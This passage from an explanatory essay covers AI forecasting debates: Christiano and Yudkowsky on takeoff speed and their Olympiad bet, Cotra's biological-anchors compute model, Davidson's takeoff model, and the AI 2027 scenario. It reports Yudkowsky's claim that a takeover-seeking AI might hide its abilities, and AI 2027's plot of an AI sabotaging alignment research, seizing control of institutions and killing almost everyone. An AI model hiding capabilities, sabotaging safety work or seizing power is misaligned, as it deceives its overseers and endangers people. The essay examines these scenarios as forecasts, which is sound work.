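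World output currently doubles about every 25 years. To double in four, it would have to grow by an average of 19% a year. Suppose growth is 10%, 20%, 25% and 30% in four successive years. Output more than doubles (1.1 × 1.2 × 1.25 × 1.3 ≈ 2.1), so the takeoff is slow even if output doubles again in a single year soon afterwards. If growth is instead 3%, 4%, 6% and 20% in the four years before the one-year doubling, output rises by only 36% and the takeoff is fast. A slow takeoff in this sense could still take the economy from ordinary growth to yearly doublings within a decade.

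Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes before the best one and is usually almost as useful. Investors have strong reasons to build the worse version. If a company could raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone else could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train a less powerful AI that would still transform the world. The earlier investors would have made extraordinary profits for six months.

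He also thinks jumps mostly happen in neglected fields. In his view, AlphaGo looked like a jump because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had been setting the records. He expects that once companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, they will have found most of the easy improvements, so it will be hard for anyone to leap ahead.

Christiano added that a slower takeoff means AI has large effects sooner. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2040 whichever view is right. If takeoff is slow, weaker AI may be transforming the economy by 2034, but if it is fast, little may change until 2039. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later as well. If they expect it in 2050, with large effects from 2044, those effects come later than on the fast view. Christiano's claim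 holds if the date of superintelligence is fixed, but Yudkowsky is right that the two groups tend to expect different dates.

The speed of takeoff affects how people should prepare. In a slow takeoff, researchers could test AIs slightly below human level, and governments would see that something dramatic was happening. In a fast one, researchers would need safety methods ready in advance, and whoever built the first AI to take off might control what happened next. But a slow takeoff is not necessarily safer. One participant in the discussions pointed out that plans made beforehand could become useless as the world changed, and that fairly crude AI systems could cause a catastrophe before superintelligence existed.

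### Yudkowsky's objections

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's post passage by passage in an online chat, and the two then argued directly. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* looks back on this and related exchanges. They are named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works.

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come before a world-changing one, but denied that it would have nearly as large an effect. He said nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. The first nuclear reactor was very nearly able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did so, but this gave the world no useful warning. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to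 a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the rate of improvement has not changed.

Yudkowsky's favourite example was human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as people but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Astral Codex Ten roughly converts this to AI's timescale. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian period correspond to the history of AI since 1955, the seven million years between chimpanzee-like ancestors and humans correspond to about one year, which would be too short for a four-year doubling.

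Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or make technology, so small changes could produce a huge improvement in these neglected abilities. But AI companies want their products to be useful, and they will make any small change that greatly increases usefulness as soon as they find it. Yudkowsky granted that the difference in aims might matter, but he thought human evolution still showed that a small change to a mind can produce a very wide range of abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for.

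Christiano's reply seems to show that no one can infer a takeoff speed from the fossil record. But it does not rule out a similar jump in AI, because companies can only make a useful change after someone has thought of it.

Christiano also argued that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky answered with an example from nuclear physics. In a reactor, each neutron can set off a reaction that releases more neutrons. With 1,000 neutrons at the start, if each leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, about 7 are left after 5,000 rounds. If each leads to 1.001, there are about 148,000. A small design change can therefore make an enormous difference. AI might behave similarly if each improvement at first leads to slightly less than one further improvement on average, and later to slightly more than one.

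In Christiano's picture, people and AI work on AI research together, and AI's share of the work grows steadily. At some point AI doubles the field's speed. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three months. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, an unlimited number would fit into a year, so progress could be continuous and still become extremely fast.

Continuity alone is therefore not enough for a slow takeoff by Christiano's own test. The middle stage must also last for years and have a large effect on output. Yudkowsky raised this objection, saying that Christiano took "before" to mean five years before, when it could mean five days. Researchers have since tried to estimate how long this stage would last by modeling accelerating software progress.

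Astral Codex Ten sides mostly with Christiano. In many laboratories, interns do most of the work and need a brilliant professor only for the hardest problems, which suggests that an AI can do two-thirds of the research before it can do all of it. Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff requires AI to help a little, then stop becoming more useful for a while, and then become superintelligent. That sequence is possible, but it is a more specific prediction than steady improvement, so it needs more evidence.

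Yudkowsky also rejected world output as a measure. He argued that an AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but regulators would still take as long to approve it. Better AI would not make it legal to build more houses or move freely between countries. He expected output to stay roughly on trend until an AI became powerful enough to ignore the rules, at which point he expected it to kill everyone. An AI that wanted to take over might also hide its abilities until it was ready, which would keep them out of the statistics. Christiano thought there was plenty of room for growth in factories, robots, solar panels, mining and computer chips, and he thought it unlikely that every country would block that growth.

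If Yudkowsky is right about regulation, takeoff could be fast by Christiano's test even if the technology improves smoothly. Two forecasters might both give fast takeoff an 80% chance, one because they expect a sudden breakthrough and the other because they expect governments to delay the use of gradually improving technology. They would need to watch for quite different evidence.

The last major objection concerned investment. Yudkowsky thought that trillions of dollars could go into AI while a small group found the decisive method in a nearby area where few people were looking. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with everyone working on transport. A commenter added that Christiano's rule about crowded fields depends on how a field is defined. Balloons and airships had attracted many inventors to flight by 1903, but few people were working on powered aeroplanes.

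Christiano answered that new methods usually start out worse than the ones they replace, and that in a field many people care about, investors tend to fund a promising method before it overtakes the old one. He gave solar power, digital computers and early cars as examples. This is a reasonable rule for products that take years to develop and sell, but it may be less reliable for software, where a new idea can quickly be running on thousands of computers.

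### Choosing a reference class

Much of the debate consisted of each side offering past cases and the other explaining why they did not count.

| Past case | Used by | What happened | Why it may be a poor guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural and industrial revolutions | Hanson, Christiano | The economy changed over decades or longer | People did all the inventing |
| Chess programs | Christiano | They improved along a fairly steady curve | Chess is a single, narrow skill |
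| Chimpanzees and humans | Yudkowsky | A modest biological change had enormous effects | Evolution was not trying to produce technology |
| Nuclear weapons | Yudkowsky | The first bomb that worked could destroy a city | Chain reactions have a sharp physical threshold, and AI may not |
| AlphaGo | Yudkowsky | It was far better than earlier Go programs | Few people had invested much in Go programs before |

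Astral Codex Ten calls this habit "reference class tennis" and notes that enough comparisons are possible to support any conclusion. Yudkowsky had similarly argued in 2013 that forecasters should study how self-improvement would work instead of trading analogies, but he still used the chimpanzee analogy repeatedly in 2021.

Forecasters can make better use of these cases by considering the reasons in the last column. Someone who thinks money makes progress smooth should give more weight to chess programs and less to AlphaGo. Someone who thinks intelligence has a threshold should take nuclear weapons more seriously. The choice of cases then depends on claims that others can examine, although nobody has yet shown how much weight each one deserves.

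Even the cases that seem to favour slow takeoff are ambiguous. AI Impacts, a research group, examined estimates of world output going back to prehistory. Around the agricultural revolution, it found two occasions when output doubled in some period without having first doubled over a period four times as long. These doublings were fast by the relative standard in Christiano's test, although they took far longer than a year. Christiano had intended his threshold to be more abrupt than anything in history, and he accepted that he had been wrong. However, he doubted the ancient figures and expected later revisions to make the changes look smoother.

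The two sides could also disagree about whether a single event had been smooth, and GPT-3 is the best example. One commenter plotted how well language models predicted the next word in a standard collection of text, and found that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the earlier trend. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have used this measure to predict when models would begin to do useful things. A small improvement in predicting words had separated a toy from a model with surprising new abilities. Yudkowsky agreed, and said there might be plenty of smooth trends to look back on even as the world ended.

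Christiano offered to predict gradual change in whatever Yudkowsky thought important, including the money people paid for AI and the jobs it did. This was a fair challenge. Smoothness is not much use to a forecaster if the only measure that shows it is picked after the event. But anyone who says the important changes will be sudden should also be able to name some of them beforehand.

### The weights they gave

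Christiano did not think fast takeoff was especially unlikely. In a comment on the 2021 discussions, he gave it about a 30% chance by his output test, and gave 10–20% to the more extreme world Yudkowsky imagined. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he again started from 30% for a "hard" takeoff. Astral Codex Ten reports that he put it at about a third.

Christiano said he split the remaining 70% between slow takeoff and several other unusual futures, each of which he gave around 10–20%. These included one with no runaway growth and one in which a single power stopped economic growth before output could double in four years. He asked whether this counted as confidence, since it would be hard to give each strange possibility a much higher probability without neglecting the others.

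Yudkowsky gave no comparable number for takeoff. He said there were overwhelming reasons to expect no four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling, if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as a one-year doubling. He also described trillions of dollars in AI revenue before the end as "pretty darn prohibited" by his view. But he said he could not rule out large economic effects from less general AI, and that 10% growth caused by AI would look like the start of the world Christiano expected.

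Yudkowsky did not state his probability of fast takeoff. If it was, for example, 95%, Christiano, starting from 30%, would need five or six independent pieces of evidence that each doubled his odds to reach the same figure.

The debate seems to have had a modest effect on other people's views. On Metaculus, the forecast probability that Christiano's four-year doubling would come first fell by about four percentage points, to 69%. In a simple survey, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Christiano) to 9 (strong agreement with Yudkowsky). An answer of 7 does not correspond to any particular probability of fast takeoff, so the survey shows only the direction in which respondents moved.

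### Why they struggled to find a bet

Christiano wanted to test his and Yudkowsky's views against events in the next few years. He was tired of hearing that developments such as GPT-3 had surprised people who thought like him, and offered to bet on almost anything. Yudkowsky was willing in principle, but they struggled to find a question on which they disagreed.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected existing trends to continue in the short term. Yudkowsky summarised his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. The two stories look the same for most of the time before takeoff. The final stages would look very different, but by then it might be too late to learn anything useful from the result or to collect winnings from a bet.

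Christiano suggested one bet about the period just before takeoff. He gave a 25% chance that, before 2045, automation would clearly cause the world economy to grow by more than 10% a year for four years running. Yudkowsky would win if growth jumped, for instance from under 10% one year to 50% the next. Christiano admitted that the bet was unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

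They also tried to find a bet about Codex, an early AI system for writing code. Christiano expected its revenue to reach something under $10 million a year fairly quickly and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. He was happy to bet on "literally anything else" against a specific smooth path. Christiano wanted to bet on large jumps in value instead, because product failures would surprise him no more than they would Yudkowsky. They could not agree on how to measure jumpiness.

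Another problem with Yudkowsky's position was that, by his own account, it was hard to find any interesting event in the next five years to which he would give a 75% probability and Christiano 25%. He said the future was too hard to predict. Someone who spreads probability widely is rarely badly wrong about a particular event, but also rarely makes an impressive prediction. Christiano thought Yudkowsky should therefore not claim that recent history had vindicated him.

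A large set of bets on unlikely events could have given evidence for one view over the other. Christiano considered eight independent events, each of which he thought 4% likely and Yudkowsky 12%. If none happened, the results would favour Christiano by a factor of two, since (0.96 ÷ 0.88)⁸ ≈ 2. If exactly one happened, they would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.6. The two men never put together such a set of bets. Astral Codex Ten found their direct conversation rather disappointing for this reason, though it did lead to one bet.

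### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In this annual competition, school students try to solve six very difficult problems. A gold medal usually requires about five correct solutions, though in some years four are enough.

Christiano began with a probability of about 1% for 2024 and less than 4% for 2025. He looked at past problems, realised how often four solutions had been enough, and raised his estimate for gold to 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of the competitions, but Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

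Christiano set out the terms of the bet in early 2022. An AI built before the International Math Olympiad had to be capable of winning gold under the competition's time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Some people were unsure whether an AI built later in 2025 would count. On Manifold's prediction market for the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that he had meant an AI that existed when the competition took place. Manifold later listed only 2023 to 2025 as qualifying years and said the market would resolve to yes if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

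An AI from Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, but this did not count, and Christiano had said in advance that a silver medal would not change his mind. OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that its AI had achieved gold, according to a comment in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. Google reported a gold-medal result within days. The market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed it, so Yudkowsky won.

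Yudkowsky had given an AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano had given it 8%, so the win favoured Yudkowsky's forecast by a likelihood ratio of at least 16 ÷ 8 = 2. If no AI had won gold, the ratio in Christiano's favour would have been only 92 ÷ 84, or about 1.1, because both men thought gold was unlikely.

Trusting one forecaster twice as much as the other can have only a modest effect on a combined estimate. Suppose a third party takes a 30% probability of fast takeoff from Christiano and, for illustration, 90% from Yudkowsky. Trusting both men equally gives an average of 60%, while trusting Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano gives 70%.

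Even that is probably too large a change. One commenter suggested a factor of about 1.05 instead of 2, because neither man had spent much time on the question. That would move the third party from 60% to only 61%. Christiano agreed that it would be unreasonable to tell people to double their trust in the winner. He thought the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, and was a poor test of their wider views. People also already had other evidence about each man's judgement.

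A more useful question is how much more likely gold was if takeoff will be hard than if it will not. Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal might move him from 30% to 50% on hard takeoff, which implies a likelihood ratio of 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.3. Given his 8% overall probability of gold, this implies that he gave it about a 13% chance if takeoff would be hard and a 6% chance otherwise. He said the change might be somewhat smaller if AI won gold in only some of the forecast years and could not solve the hardest problems. Since AI reached gold only in the last of those years, the smaller change may be right.

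Other people need not make the same update. Christiano expected gold to be very difficult, so an early success suggested to him that a burst of engineering effort could produce sudden progress. Someone who had given gold a 50% chance if takeoff would be fast and a 40% chance otherwise would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, which would raise their probability of fast takeoff from 30% to 35%. Many people had good reasons to expect gold that had nothing to do with takeoff. One commenter told Christiano that most deep-learning researchers would probably go higher than 16%. But Metaculus forecasters had given a stricter version of the challenge about an 8% chance by 2025, so Christiano's forecast was not unusual.

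The bet also left out most of what the two men disagreed about. Christiano pointed out that AI's Olympiad performance had almost no earlier trend, that companies had invested little in the field, and that solving such problems had little economic value. A surprise there was therefore weak evidence about whether progress would be smooth in areas where companies were spending heavily. He thought the result would be better evidence of how soon powerful AI might arrive, and expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

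The medals bear on one disagreement that Yudkowsky and Christiano identified in 2021 but didn't manage to bet on. Christiano thought that in many tasks AI would move slowly through the range of human ability. He took Yudkowsky's view to imply a quick passage from much worse than people to much better. AI went from silver to gold at the Olympiad in a year, but neither man had said in advance how long a slow passage should take.

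## Biological anchors: the same compute estimates with different weights

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when a company could first afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. She also published the spreadsheets behind it, so critics could keep her model, change the inputs they disagreed with and see how the forecast date changed.

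### The hypotheses and their weights

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) treated computation as the main constraint on AI progress. She measured it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. OpenAI used about 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, and nobody knew how many more transformative AI would need. To estimate this, Cotra set out six ways of comparing the training of an AI with the making of a human brain, since the brain shows that general intelligence is possible. The weights below are hers, and the compute requirements are the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 summary of her report.

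| Hypothesis | What training transformative AI would resemble | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain growing up, to the age of 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized neural network on tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
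| Medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Something that needs even more computation | Unknown | 10% |

Some of these estimates start from multiplication. Cotra took the brain to perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and 32 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a 2019 AI that played a video game. Cotra expected training an AI to take far more, because AI systems learn from many more examples than children do, so she raised the estimate by a factor of a thousand or more. For evolution, she assumed about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with the brain of a tiny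 worm. Together they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds.

The three brain-sized networks differ only in their *effective horizon length*, which is roughly how much experience an AI needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but one that runs a research project may wait months. Cotra multiplied three quantities:

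training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

Cotra's estimates come to roughly 10³⁰ FLOP for each second of horizon, so a horizon of 30 seconds needs about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, and a horizon of a year needs about a million times more. She called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

She gave the lifetime hypothesis only 5%, partly because, if it were true, some company could probably have trained transformative AI already. She favoured the medium horizon because she expected researchers to find ways to teach long tasks through shorter ones. But she said the weights depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. She gave "none of these" 10%, thought 25% would be defensible, and could not see how anyone would defend 50%.

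### From computation to dates

Cotra then forecast how much computation a company could buy. She expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, which would pay for about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After that, spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. On these assumptions, *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year (1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32) until spending reaches its limit.

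The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is then the weighted sum of the chances under each hypothesis. Cotra's model gave about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median from 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

These are estimates of when a company could afford a training run. The company might need longer to gather the data or solve the engineering problems, or it might find a cheaper method. Cotra guessed that these effects roughly cancelled out near the median.

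### Changing only the weights

A simplified version of the model shows how much the weights matter. It uses a single compute requirement for each hypothesis, applies Cotra's trends from 2025, and lets spending grow by 3% a year once it reaches the limit. The lifetime requirement becomes affordable in 2029, the short horizon in 2039, the genome in 2041, the medium horizon in 2047, the long horizon in 2057 and evolution in 2072.

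With Cotra's weights, the median falls on the medium horizon, in 2047, five years earlier than in her full model. The full model also includes a wide spread around each estimate and a gradual levelling-off in hardware and algorithms. The table compares her weights with two sets from Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) and with a more sceptical set. Cotra could see how someone might give only about a third of the weight to the long horizon and all anchors that need less compute. The sceptical set does this and splits the rest equally between evolution and "none of these".

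| Weights | Affordable by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 65% | 2047 |
| Hobbhahn's best guess | 70% | 2047 |
| Hobbhahn's aggressive estimate | 77% | 2039 |
| Sceptical | 27% | 2072 |

Different weights can therefore move the date by decades, and every set in the table is one that a serious person has proposed or could find reasonable. But Hobbhahn's best-guess weights hardly change the result on their own. His full model gave a median of 2036, compared with Cotra's 2052, so most of the difference must come from his other inputs.

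Hobbhahn made two large changes. He expected algorithms to double in efficiency every 1.3 to 1.6 years, where Cotra had said 2 to 3.5. He also thought transformative AI could run on about a third as much computation as the brain, while Cotra had assumed ten times as much as the brain. She estimated that a tenfold change in the computation needed to run the model changes the training requirement about a hundredfold, because a larger model also needs more data. Hobbhahn's figure is about a thirtieth of hers, so it cuts the training requirement by a factor of about a thousand. At her rate of growth, that requirement would be met seven or eight years sooner.

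The economist David Roodman, whose review appears in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, mainly criticised the way Cotra combined the hypotheses. Her "ecumenical" approach treats them as rivals, of which one is right. The discussion of Roodman's review describes another method, which treats two estimates as separate measurements of the same quantity. Suppose two estimates are 10³² and 10³⁶, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Both methods give an average of 10³⁴, but the standard deviation is 2.8 orders of magnitude if the estimates are rivals and only 1.4 if they are independent measurements. Cotra's approach seems more reasonable here, since the brain and evolution are hardly independent measurements of what an AI needs.

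### A trillion times more computation

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, offered a way to argue about the compute requirement without choosing between biological comparisons. He imagined that all computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Over the next five years, the companies that used 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar and GPT-3 would have used 10³⁵ instead. He asked how likely it is that somebody would have built transformative AI. Kokotajlo considered this question the most important crux in debates about timelines, because the answer depends on whether more computation would be enough without new ideas.

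In Cotra's table, the hypotheses with central estimates below 10³⁵ FLOP have a total weight of 65%. Someone who answers Kokotajlo's question with 90% has to take 25 points away from the long horizon, evolution and "none of these". They probably also have to give more probability to much smaller amounts of computation. If they spread the 90% evenly over the twelve orders of magnitude, 45% falls in the first six, below 10²⁹ FLOP. Only Cotra's lifetime hypothesis, with a weight of 5%, has a central estimate that low.

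Spreading the 90% evenly across the range is the weakest step. With 10³⁵ FLOP, researchers could try brute-force methods, such as evolving AI systems in simulated worlds, that would be hopeless with 10²⁹. A forecaster who relies on those methods should put most of the 90% near the top of the range, while one who thinks larger versions of GPT-3 would be enough has more reason to spread it out.

A poll of readers suggested that almost everyone would answer at least 80%, but Kokotajlo later met people who gave lower numbers. He granted that language models might stop improving with scale, because they had followed a steady trend over about five orders of magnitude and the hypothetical requires twelve more.

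### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole method was a mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he imagines arguing in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had projected that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. He argues that knowing how much computation a brain or evolution uses helps very little in predicting when AI will arrive, because the computation an AI needs depends on its design. Researchers may find designs that nobody could have predicted from trends in algorithmic efficiency. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares this to aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but many people could build in 1920.

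Yudkowsky also believed Cotra's dates were too late, but for other reasons. He thought either current methods would succeed quickly or people would discover better ones well before the 2050s.

Defenders replied that Cotra never claimed AI would have to resemble a brain. Epoch AI describes training one enormous model as an unusually brute-force approach, so the date when a company can afford it is a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI will arrive. This answers the charge that the estimate is irrelevant, but it also implies that people should expect transformative AI somewhat earlier than 2052, which is closer to what Yudkowsky believed.

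A reviewer commenting on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's announcement of the report, defended her framework differently, arguing that people who think data matters more than computation can still use it by raising the requirement and forecasting how fast data collection will improve. The reviewer compared the framework to climate models and thought everyone's timelines should come from some variation on it, even though the reviewer's own estimate of the requirement was much lower than Cotra's. Because the framework is this flexible, it is useful for locating disagreements, but using it does not commit anyone to a particular date.

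Astral Codex Ten finds that, as of 2026, no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared, and that AI has mostly improved in measurable, predictable ways. But his timeline was closer to current forecasts than Cotra's. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's date, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the other anchors contributed very little.

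### The 2023 dialogue

In the written dialogue *AI Timelines* (2023), Cotra, Kokotajlo and Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. Kokotajlo's median was 2027, Cotra's was 2036, and Erdil's was 2063.

Despite their different dates, Cotra and Kokotajlo both relied on compute-based models, and Erdil thought such models deserved considerable weight, though he did not think they could justify such extraordinary predictions by themselves. Cotra and Kokotajlo agreed that useful AI products had arrived more slowly than they had expected. Cotra took this as a sign that AI would be slow to speed up AI research as well, but Kokotajlo thought companies could avoid much of the delay when they built tools only for their own staff.

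Cotra and Kokotajlo also disagreed about whether transformative AI would arrive before chips ran short. For a few years, companies could train much larger models just by spending more money, but after that they would have to wait for new chip factories. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the shortage, and Cotra thought it would probably arrive afterwards.

Erdil expected many obstacles that nobody had yet thought of. He also doubted that skill at short tasks would carry over to long ones, a doubt closely related to the question of horizon length in Cotra's report. If an AI that has learned to fix a small bug can run a month-long project with little extra training, the short-horizon hypothesis deserves most of the weight. If it has to practise on thousands of month-long projects, most of the weight should go to the long-horizon hypothesis, which requires about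 100,000 times more training compute.

There is now some evidence on this crux. METR's tests show that AI systems have progressed from completing tasks that take people seconds to completing tasks that take people hours, which favours Cotra and Kokotajlo. But these are mostly software tasks with clear goals, and Naam's figures for real work are much lower. A later commenter on *AI Timelines* judged that AI was progressing substantially faster than in the median future Erdil described, and that Kokotajlo had been somewhat too aggressive about 2024.

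### Davidson's model of takeoff speed

Cotra's model gives a date for transformative AI but no takeoff speed. In 2023, Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, extended it to estimate both. In his model, takeoff starts when AI could do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value, and ends when it could do 100%. The length of takeoff depends on how much more effective compute AI needs to reach 100% than to reach 20%, and on how fast effective compute grows between those two points.

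Suppose automating 100% of cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20%. Takeoff from 20% to 100% then lasts about ten years if effective compute grows two and a half times a year, or four years if it grows tenfold a year.

Growth also speeds up during takeoff because AI does more and more of the research. In a simple case, researchers hand some of their tasks to AI and divide their time equally among the rest. When AI does 20% of the tasks, each remaining task gets 1.25 times as much human effort as before (1 ÷ 0.8). At 50% each gets twice as much, and at 90% ten times as much. The extra effort produces better chips and algorithms, which let AI take over further tasks, and investors spend more as AI becomes more profitable. But new ideas become harder to find, which slows growth. Davidson's median estimate for the length of the whole takeoff was about three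 years.

Two forecasters can agree about how much effective compute full automation needs and still disagree about takeoff speed. Suppose both say 10³⁵ FLOP. If one thinks AI could do 20% of tasks with a hundredth of that, takeoff starts at 10³³ FLOP and may be over quickly. If the other thinks a millionth would be enough, takeoff starts much sooner, at 10²⁹ FLOP, and lasts longer. Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued about much the same thing, whether a slightly worse AI would be almost as useful. Davidson's model represents this disagreement as a number that people can estimate, but nobody could measure it in 2023, so he had to infer it from indirect evidence.

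### Newer inputs and later forecasts

Davidson's additions moved the median date for AGI about ten years earlier, to 2043, and better data later moved it earlier still. Astral Codex Ten reports that in 2025 John Crox compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's figures for recent years. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computation. But they had ignored the growing length of training runs and badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year rather than the 30% they assumed. Over five years, 200% a year compounds to a 243-fold improvement, compared with 3.7-fold at 30%.

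Cotra had based her estimate mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers had been able to work directly on image recognition but could not yet do so on transformative tasks. Even without this adjustment, her figure would have been far too low. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress can differ tenfold between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple improvements. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

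When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030. The AI Futures Project similarly says newer inputs move the model's date from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten notes that 2030 fits current opinion, but that only shows agreement with other forecasts, and nobody can check the corrected model's accuracy yet because AGI has not arrived.

Faster growth also makes the weights matter less. The short and long horizons differ by five orders of magnitude. At the growth rate Cotra assumed before spending reached its limit, effective compute takes about 13 years to grow by that much. At Epoch's rate of 10.7 times a year, it takes about five. Two people who disagree just as much about horizon length will therefore give closer dates if both expect this growth to continue. If chips or money run short, their dates will move apart again.

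Cotra soon revised her own forecast. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she wrote that the report's median of about 2050 had been close to her overall view in 2020. By 2022, her median was 2040. Astral Codex Ten supposes it is now even earlier. Hobbhahn also revised his forecast, and by December 2023 his median for AGI was 2030 or earlier.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have changed less. When his team began writing *AI 2027*, its pace of events was similar to his median, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). His later medians, 2028 at publication and 2030 in early 2026, concern somewhat different events, so the difference may not mean he changed his mind. Erdil was still arguing in 2025 that AI would need decades to automate remote work.

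## AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two widely read texts published in April 2025 described futures about as far apart as Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which a company builds superintelligence in less than three years. About two weeks later, in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued that AI would transform the economy and society over decades, as earlier technologies such as electricity had. The two groups later wrote a joint statement and found that they agreed on much of what would happen under given conditions.

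### The story in AI 2027

AI 2027 begins in mid-2025 and follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. Lifland, one of the authors, described the plot in an August 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP. Until the end of 2026, AI mainly gets better at writing code. By early 2026 it makes AI software progress 1.5 times as fast as human researchers alone would, and by early 2027 it has almost automated coding. China, which is well behind, then steals OpenBrain's model. During 2027, AI takes over the rest of the research, and each generation is better than the last at designing its successor. OpenBrain goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.

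OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep its goals in line with theirs. Someone resigns and leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. The story has an ending for each outcome of the vote. If OpenBrain races on, AI gradually takes charge of companies and governments, robots build more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If OpenBrain slows down, it switches to a safer kind of AI and humans survive, though Lifland agrees that this ending depends on several pieces of luck.

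AI 2027 predicted that superhuman AI would have more impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had, and called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the 2020s. It made much weaker claims about its plot. Lifland says he and his coauthors tried to pick the most likely outcome on the main points, such as the timing, the role of governments and whether the AI's goals would match people's. They then filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely.

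The AI 2027 team thought the racing ending was more likely, but wrote a second ending because they wanted to work out what success would take and worried that a single ending would make them look too certain. They tried to write a happier ending in which the slowdown lasted much longer than a few months, but could not make the politics believable.

### Three authors, three dates

The joint statement *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, gives the median forecasts of AI 2027's three full-time authors for "strong AGI". It defines this as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

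| Author | Median in April 2025 | Median in November 2025 |
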